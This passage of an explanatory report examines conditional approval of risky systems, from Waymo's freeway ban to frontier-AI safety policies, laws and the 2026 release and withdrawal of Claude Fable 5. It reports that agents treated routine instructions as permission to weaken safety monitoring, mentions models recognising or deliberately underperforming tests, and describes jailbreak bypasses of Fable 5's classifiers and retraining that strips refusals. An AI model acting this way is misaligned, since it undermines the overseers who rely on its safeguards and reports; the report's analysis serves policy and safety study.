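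The repair did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that these incidents followed earlier restrictions and fixes, which Waymo had made after similar incidents on May 18.

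The July return shows the difference between making a repair and confirming it. According to Gizmodo, Waymo told reporters that it had installed updates "designed to improve performance around freeway construction zones". That describes the updates' purpose, but an approver would have wanted to know how many closures the updated cars had met and how many they had entered. Nor can anyone calculate a failure rate from the 13 known errors without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, Waymo would need its cars to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake, though it could simulate some of them.

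Waymo must now show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). As reported, this condition has no pass mark, so Waymo and the DMV could easily disagree about whether the company has met it. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no date for a decision.

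It is also unclear how Waymo will gather the evidence. KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as rides, while Potter reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. If Waymo can't run those tests in California, it will have to rely on simulation, private tracks and other states.

The DMV was right to act on the near misses in November, even though, as Waymo points out, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. Road workers behind a line of cones have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and a stopping rule based only on injuries would have let the fault continue until somebody was hit.

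### Evidence that only use can supply

Waymo's overall record looked good when the DMV acted. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. It also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

No test before release could have provided this evidence. Suppose, as a round figure, that human drivers have one injury crash every 250,000 miles. A driverless car that was just as dangerous would finish 50,000 test miles without an injury crash about four times in five, and a car five times as dangerous would still do so more than a third of the time. Over 270 million miles, the human rate would produce about 1,080 injury crashes and a rate 82% lower would produce about 194, a difference too large to be explained by luck.

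The test miles are still useful for finding common faults, such as braking for no reason. But only large-scale use can show whether the cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do, and the permit steps let Waymo build up that use gradually.

An average over all those miles is weak evidence about rare situations. A car could be much safer than a person at ordinary junctions and worse at a closed freeway lane. The DMV's order is consistent with both, because it stops Waymo's freeway rides and leaves its city rides alone. If it had stopped the city rides too, many passengers would have gone back to human drivers, and more people would have been hurt, according to Waymo's figures. Waymo benefits if those figures look good, and they depend on the human drivers it chose for the comparison. Even if the true reduction were half as large, a narrow restriction would be better than a complete ban.

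### What ends an approval

An approval is based on evidence about one system in one setting, so it should end when either changes enough. In California, a company must apply again before it changes its cars' level of automation, vehicle model, road types, operating area or hours. It must also reapply before it removes a restriction or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Each new application requires at least 25,000 more test miles for ordinary cars, half the original requirement.

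Software updates are not on the list, so a company has to apply again if it raises its cars' top speed by 20 miles an hour, but not if it rewrites how they recognise roadworks. Updates are left out because companies must make them when safety requires it, and waiting for approval could delay an urgent repair. An approver could allow urgent updates at once and require the makers to repeat particular tests within a few days, including tests in construction zones for Waymo.

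Saparning offers a more general list in his proposed certificates, which describe a deployment by its model, data, the actions it can take, human oversight, technical controls and intended use. A change in any of these is a good reason to review the approval. But the list covers only the system and its owner's plans, so an approver should add the people who might attack the system. The table applies this to the invented refund agent.

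| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | 1,000 new hidden instructions and 5,000 ordinary notes |
| Tools | The agent can now issue gift cards | Whether a gift card gets around the $50 limit |
| Users | The retailer opens shops in Portugal | Attacks and ordinary notes in Portuguese |
| Threat | Somebody posts a working note online | That note and variations on it, the same day |
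| Time | Six months pass without a visible change | The full set of tests |

The effect of new tools on risk is easy to underestimate because the model itself stays the same. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, prompts and tools, and on the other systems it interacts with. They consider methods for anticipating misuse of such systems immature. An approver who waits for a new model before retesting could therefore miss a large change in risk.

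A limit enforced outside the model usually needs less retesting. If the supplier replaces the model, the testers should attack the classifier and the agent again from scratch, but the payment system will still hold refunds above $50. A few attempts to exceed that limit would be enough to confirm that it is still connected.

A safeguard can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The easiest check, whether the safeguard is on, should therefore run much more often than the others. The retailer could run it every morning.

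### Choosing an expiry date

A California deployment permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. This can work because the DMV has strong powers to intervene, but it depends on somebody noticing a problem. Saparning's certificates would expire on a set date, which suits threats that grow without any visible event, such as attackers slowly learning what the classifier misses.

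How long an approval should last depends on how quickly its evidence goes out of date. For the refund agent, six months might be reasonable, with a smaller test every month. The fraud team could write 200 new hidden instructions each month, and the agent would take the full test early if two or more worked. If the success rate of attacks had risen back to 3%, the monthly test would detect it about 98% of the time. A classifier still at its pass mark of 0.2% would trigger an unnecessary full test about one month in sixteen.

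Renewal should depend on the test results. If an official can renew the approval with just a signature, the expiry date will soon become a formality, as often happens with waivers.

### Follow-up studies that arrive late

An expiry date is most valuable when some of the evidence is still to come. Among the cancer drugs that Salcher-Konrad and colleagues studied, 40% of the FDA's follow-up obligations were running late, so the agency lacked timely answers to many of its open questions. Meanwhile, the companies could keep selling the drugs.

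Lee and colleagues propose that clearances for AI medical devices lapse unless companies supply confirming data, which would give companies a strong reason to finish their studies. But if a maker is slow with the data, a hospital could lose a device that works well. The regulator could reduce that harm by ending new sales at the deadline and giving existing users another six months. It would also have to set realistic deadlines. If a study needs four years and the clearance lapses after two, the regulator will have to grant extensions routinely, and companies will learn to expect them.

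### Published weights

Stages, restrictions and expiry dates work only if somebody can still control the system after release. Waymo could identify every car affected by its recall because it owned them all. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on computers under its control. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, gives up that control.

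The developer can't limit publication to a first group of users for long, because anyone with the file can copy it for others. If testers later find a dangerous fault, the developer can take down its own copy and publish a better version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it. A deferred condition therefore has little force, because people could keep using the system after its approval ended.

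Publishing the model also separates it from many of its safeguards. A developer can use classifiers and account bans to protect a model it runs itself, but someone running their own copy can remove the classifier and has no account to ban. They can also train the model further, which may weaken its refusals. An approver therefore learns little about the published model from tests of the developer's chatbot. Before publication, red-teamers should attack the model without its external safeguards and be allowed to retrain it.

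A developer can still release a model in stages by first offering it through its own service, widening access as evidence comes in, and publishing the weights last. Publishing the weights needs the strongest evidence because nobody can reverse it, and attackers may have years to find what the testers missed. Arrow and Fisher's argument for delaying irreversible choices applies here.

When a model's weights are published, outside researchers can examine it closely, and a retailer can run its own copy without worrying that the supplier will change it overnight. The developer can no longer recall the model, but the retailer still controls the system it builds with it. For example, it can limit a refund agent to 2,000 conversations a day, hold refunds above $50 and switch the agent off.

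## Company rules and laws that make release conditional

Developers of frontier models publish their own conditions for release, and several governments have added legal ones. Under the company rules, the developer usually decides whether it has met the conditions. Most American laws now in force require a published policy, a report or an audit, but let the company decide whether to release the model.

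### Twelve company policies

In nearly all the company policies, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. All twelve describe safeguards for release, but only nine set conditions for calling off a release and eight for halting development, while Cohere's sets neither.

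These counts don't show how firm each promise is. METR counted both Meta and xAI as having thresholds. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches the company's critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so the field's newness explains only part of the low scores.

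Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, so there is no defined threshold for meeting a condition. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

The researchers scored the companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. They also judged the policies against an ideal that one of the researchers had helped devise. Anthropic and Google have replaced their policies since both comparisons, so the scores apply to earlier versions.

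### Anthropic

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

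| Dangerous capability | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including classifiers and red-teaming | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
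| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply the same protections to more kinds of use | The same argument, covering well-funded groups too |
| Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Automating AI research, or speeding it up dramatically | Log and analyse all critical development work, assess the models' alignment and get an outside review | A strong argument covering users, thieves, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

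In the first plan, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as those it originally used for this purpose, which a tester could check by attacking both and comparing the results. There is no such measure for a "strong argument", and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes one good enough.

Anthropic's experts draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it may go ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, that they have done so.

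These reports appear every three to six months, not with each release. If Anthropic publicly releases a much more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy does not require anyone outside the company to check the analysis first.

An outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the last threshold in the table and has redactions so extensive that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. They may have friends there, so the social ties that Gyges criticised at METR would not disqualify METR as a reviewer.

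The last threshold is hard to measure. A model crosses it if it could replace all Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts it as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further as a result. If computing power and methods together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement.

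In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. On November 30, its chief executive wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks a pause is wise, but requires a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

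### OpenAI

OpenAI uses two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". As METR's excerpts show, a model with High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, for example by giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat. Both ratings require safeguards before release, but only Critical also requires them during development.

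In OpenAI's framework, an internal safety advisory group reviews the evidence on the model and its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards still did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so two people following the framework could read the same red-teaming results and reach opposite decisions.

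GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already been working on the assessment for weeks, and it released Astra broadly two days after the announcement, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

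*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. An approver who relies on a developer's policy should therefore record the version used.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses three kinds of threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) focuses on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Rijo explains in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous* (2026) that an alert threshold lies just below each critical level, and that lower "tracked" levels cover harm that is significant but not severe. The alert threshold is useful because a developer that starts building safeguards only when a model becomes dangerous may be tempted to release it before the safeguards are ready.

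Google sets five critical levels, one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyber attacks, and for harmful manipulation, and two for different degrees of AI-driven AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google writes a safety case. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before the company can release the model broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

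This is close to a condition on release, though Google's own staff confirm that it is met. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest edition, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

Rijo also reports that Google treats versions as one model if their basic abilities come from the same original training run. This avoids repeating expensive tests of the model's knowledge, but Google should still retest the safeguards on each version it releases.

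In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and gave only limited access, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has sections on independent testing and on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them.

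### When a rival releases without safeguards

All three companies consider what their rivals do. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlights this provision.

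Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the risks other companies already create, but the board and the trust must approve the risk report if this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model (one past the automated research threshold) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

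Google's security measures are recommendations, and ConductAtlas notes that Google expects their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. The February 2025 edition of Google's framework added that the company's adoption of these protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound only for one company at a time. In the earlier illustration of novices attempting large-scale harm, a single assistant without safeguards added $35 million of expected harm a year. If a rival already offers such an assistant, a second one adds almost no harm, because novices can already use the first. Once both are available, the rival can make the same argument about its own assistant. Each company could then truthfully report that its own model adds little harm, even though the two together add the full $35 million.

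OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this process, though a company could meet the requirement by being only slightly better than the worst competitor. Anthropic gives this problem as the reason for its 2026 rewrite, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide whether each relevant developer's safety arguments are adequate.

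### China's numerical pass marks

China requires official clearance before some AI services open to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules do not cover systems that a company uses only internally.

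The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and gives the assessment numerical pass marks.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
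| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last two rows work together, like the two pass marks for the classifier in the invented refund agent example. The company runs the tests or hires someone to run them, and officials check the application before registering the service. A company that offers a service without registering it can be ordered to suspend it.

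The pass marks are clear but lenient. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, so a pass rules out only failure rates above about 12%. The listed risks are also mostly about content, including threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a service could pass every test in the table and still help a user break into a computer network.

Registration has not kept many services off the market. China's regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. An approver elsewhere could copy the sample sizes and paired refusal tests without the political restrictions.

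### The EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. The first set of rules covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce that risk, and can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

Under the code, a developer sets risk tiers in advance. As METR's excerpts show, the tiers must be measurable, and the developer must define at least one that its model has not reached. The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. In most cases, it must also bring in independent evaluators.

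A developer does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. Since August 2026, however, the Office has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the law's requirements, before putting a system for these uses on the market. For most uses, the provider does the assessment itself. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

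Britain does not generally require official approval of AI models. AISI tests them by agreement with the developers. The nearest legal duty is to update risk assessments, a duty Ofcom is examining in the Grok case.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

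SB 53 therefore makes release conditional on publishing information, but does not set a required level of safety. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds it legally unclear what would count as a violation. This could reward vague writing, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to block a release after three successful attacks.

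Developers also write separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers and procedures for accepting risk and reporting incidents. When OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May, it said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices the law does not require. An approver should check which document contains a promise before assuming that the law enforces it.

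New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to a condition before release, because it would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban.

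Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that from 2028 the law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such state requirement. An auditor can find that a company ignored its own rules. But a yearly audit may come months after a model's release, and following the rules proves little if they are weak.

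### Federal measures and bills

No general federal law requires approval of frontier models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. That month, however, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

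A voluntary review that companies are afraid to refuse can delay a release as a licence would, but companies have no published standard to meet and no clear right of appeal. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework.

On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against.

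Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of conditional approval because it would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm to third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Neither bill would override stronger state laws.

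In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

The table compares the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Requirement | Who confirms it | Otherwise |
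|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Four dangerous capabilities | A risk report and planned safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with outside review | Delay required only in some situations |
| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical capability | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | No release, and safeguards during development if Critical |
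| Google's framework | A critical capability level | An adequate safety case | An internal governance body | No broad release |
| China's registration | A public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment with numerical marks | The company, then the regulator | No legal public launch |
| EU code (voluntary) | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Acceptable risk and a report to the AI Office | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer must not proceed, and the AI Office can act under the AI Act |
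| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Listed uses, such as hiring | Conformity assessment | Usually the provider | No legal sale, and fines |
| SB 53, California | Large frontier developers | Published framework and release reports | The developer | Fines |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Published framework and incident reports | The developer | Fines |
| SB 315, Illinois (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit | An independent auditor | Enforcement by the state |
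| June executive order (voluntary) | Top models | Government access for up to 30 days | Government testers | No formal penalty |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Companies that sign | Safety teams and outside auditors | Auditors | No formal penalty |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models | Approval before release | A federal regulator | No release |

### The dispute over mandatory approval

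Opponents of mandatory approval object first to delay, because people have to go without safe models while a regulator examines them. Delay can also reduce safety, since a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems before criminals attack them. Officials also have an incentive to be slow, because the public will blame them if they approve a model that causes a disaster but will rarely hear about the benefits they postpone.

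A narrow rule reduces this drawback. It could apply only to models that reach a named dangerous capability, set officials a deadline for deciding, and give vetted users such as hospital security teams earlier access. Anthropic and Google have already held back models voluntarily, and a government review while a model is being held back would add little delay. The rule shouldn't cover the refund agent, because the retailer's own approver can deal with its failures.

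Others fear that large companies will shape the rules to keep out competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The concern is reasonable because applying would cost a small company as much as a large one. A $5 million review would take 1% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $500 million a year, but a start-up might not be able to pay for it.

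Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as the American state laws do and as Anthropic recommends for risk analyses. But a small company could still build a dangerous model, perhaps by modifying one whose weights someone else published. A better exemption would depend on what the model can do, and the government would pay for small companies' tests. Large companies' support for a rule shouldn't settle whether it is a good one. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would ever stop one of their own releases.

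The shortage of skilled officials may be harder to solve. Suppose a regulator has ten qualified testers, and each review needs four of them for six weeks. It can run two reviews at a time, or about 17 a year. If developers submit 36 models a year, 19 will be unreviewed after the first year and 38 after the second. The regulator would then have to delay releases for months or approve models it had barely examined.

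AISI's work shows that a government can recruit people who find serious faults. Regulators can charge fees to hire more of them and can also accept tests from private evaluators, though METR's critics already think it has too few staff. The number of reviews should therefore match the number of competent testers. If a law approves a model automatically when the deadline passes, an understaffed office will approve models without finishing their reviews. An official should at least have to state publicly that nobody has completed the review.

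The best-supported objection is that the standards are unclear. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. If the companies that build these models can't say what would make one safe, a regulator can hardly judge applications consistently. It might approve one model and refuse a similar one because a different official reviewed it.

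This objection is much weaker for particular safeguards than for safety as a whole. A regulator can set pass marks for jailbreak resistance, monitoring coverage and shutdown speed. China's rules show that a government can apply numerical marks to hundreds of services, but also that officials can easily set marks for one kind of harm and leave out another. No regulator has a reliable pass mark for misalignment, and METR doubts that present methods would even detect a higher risk of it.

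Supporters can answer all these objections by pointing to the clauses about rivals. A company that keeps its safeguards while others drop them may lose customers without making the world much safer, and its own policy may then let it relax them too. A law removes that excuse for every company it covers, but not for developers abroad, which is why Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

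## How Claude Fable 5 was released, withdrawn and restored in 2026

In 2026, one family of AI models went through most of the steps described so far. Anthropic held back the first model and said what it needed before it could release equally capable models to the public. Two months later, it decided its safeguards were good enough and released one. The US government forced the company to withdraw that model three days after launch, then let it return after a repair and a set of promises.

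### The condition set in April

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw, in an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running that system just by connecting to the machine.

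The same skill helps people repair software and attack it, so Anthropic kept the model from the public. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These organisations could start repairing flaws before criminals had anything comparable.

Anthropic also said it needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" before offering models of this class to everyone. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, which would give it evidence from real use at lower risk.

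This condition named the failure, the mitigation and the action it blocked. But "make progress" set no threshold for success, and nobody outside Anthropic had to confirm the result. As late as June 2, the company didn't think it had met the condition. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the company had "yet to develop" the highly robust safeguards needed for general release.

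### The launch on June 9

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying in its launch post that the new safeguards were robust enough for a general release. Classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. They redirect such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

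False positives do less harm when a weaker model answers the flagged request, so Anthropic could make the classifiers strict. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

On June 2, Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it launched were, by its own account, stricter than ideal, so it may have given up some precision to release the model sooner. That may explain how the safeguards went from undeveloped to sufficient in a week. Such a trade would be reasonable, and the April condition didn't mention precision. But without a pass mark, outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or the standard had dropped.

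Anthropic published more evidence than most developers do. The table gives the main results and their limits.

| Evidence at launch | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Real attackers can spend far longer |
| Testing by AISI | Progress towards a universal jailbreak | The testing period was brief |
| Tests by an outside partner | No harmful answers to cyber requests, even with 30 published jailbreak techniques | Single requests only |
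| Anthropic's tests of hacking tasks | Fable 5 made no progress | Nobody tried to evade the safeguards |
| Early use | Under 5% of sessions passed to the weaker model | Harmful and harmless requests counted together |

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,000 hours of testing without one shows with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about one every 333 hours. If the rate were that high, a hundred attackers working ten hours each would find about three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch attackers.

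AISI's result should have worried an approver most, because skilled testers were making progress when their time ran out. A few more weeks of testing would have shown whether they could succeed. Waiting would also have done less harm than usual, since many of the most important defenders already had Mythos Preview.

The session figure is an average across very different users. Anthropic passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 would often have used the weaker model.

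### The order of June 12

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls this the first known time the US has used export controls in this way.

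Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later identified the cause as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main backers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

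The government had some grounds for concern. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. If Amazon's researchers could get past them by the third day, others might too, and might extract more from the model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that officials had grown more concerned since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology and science advisers, complained that those warnings had alarmed everyone, but conceded that "there was some truth to it".

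But the order addressed that concern poorly, because it left an American criminal free to use the bypass while barring a Canadian hospital from using the model at all. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send every cybersecurity and programming request to Opus 4.8 until it fixed the fault. California's DMV later took this narrower approach with Waymo's freeway rides.

The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that existing export rules apply only awkwardly to model access. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

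Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic objected that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, all new releases would essentially stop. That objection is reasonable, since AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025, but Anthropic hadn't said beforehand what kind of bypass should lead to a recall either.

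### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had given anyone a new ability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do both, so an American export order could hardly keep these abilities from foreigners.

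Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. His statement gives Anthropic's finding some outside support, but the company ran the comparison itself and stood to gain a lot from the result.

The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers asked the model to do. Someone demonstrating a bypass may choose easy tasks, because these are enough to prove it works. To find out how dangerous the bypass is, testers would need to try it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no abilities that weaker models lack, but its post doesn't describe how it established this.

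Part of Anthropic's explanation is that the classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests to leave a margin around the dangerous ones. A bypass that only gets requests within this margin through does little harm, and Anthropic says every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this kind.

To settle such disputes, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
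- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

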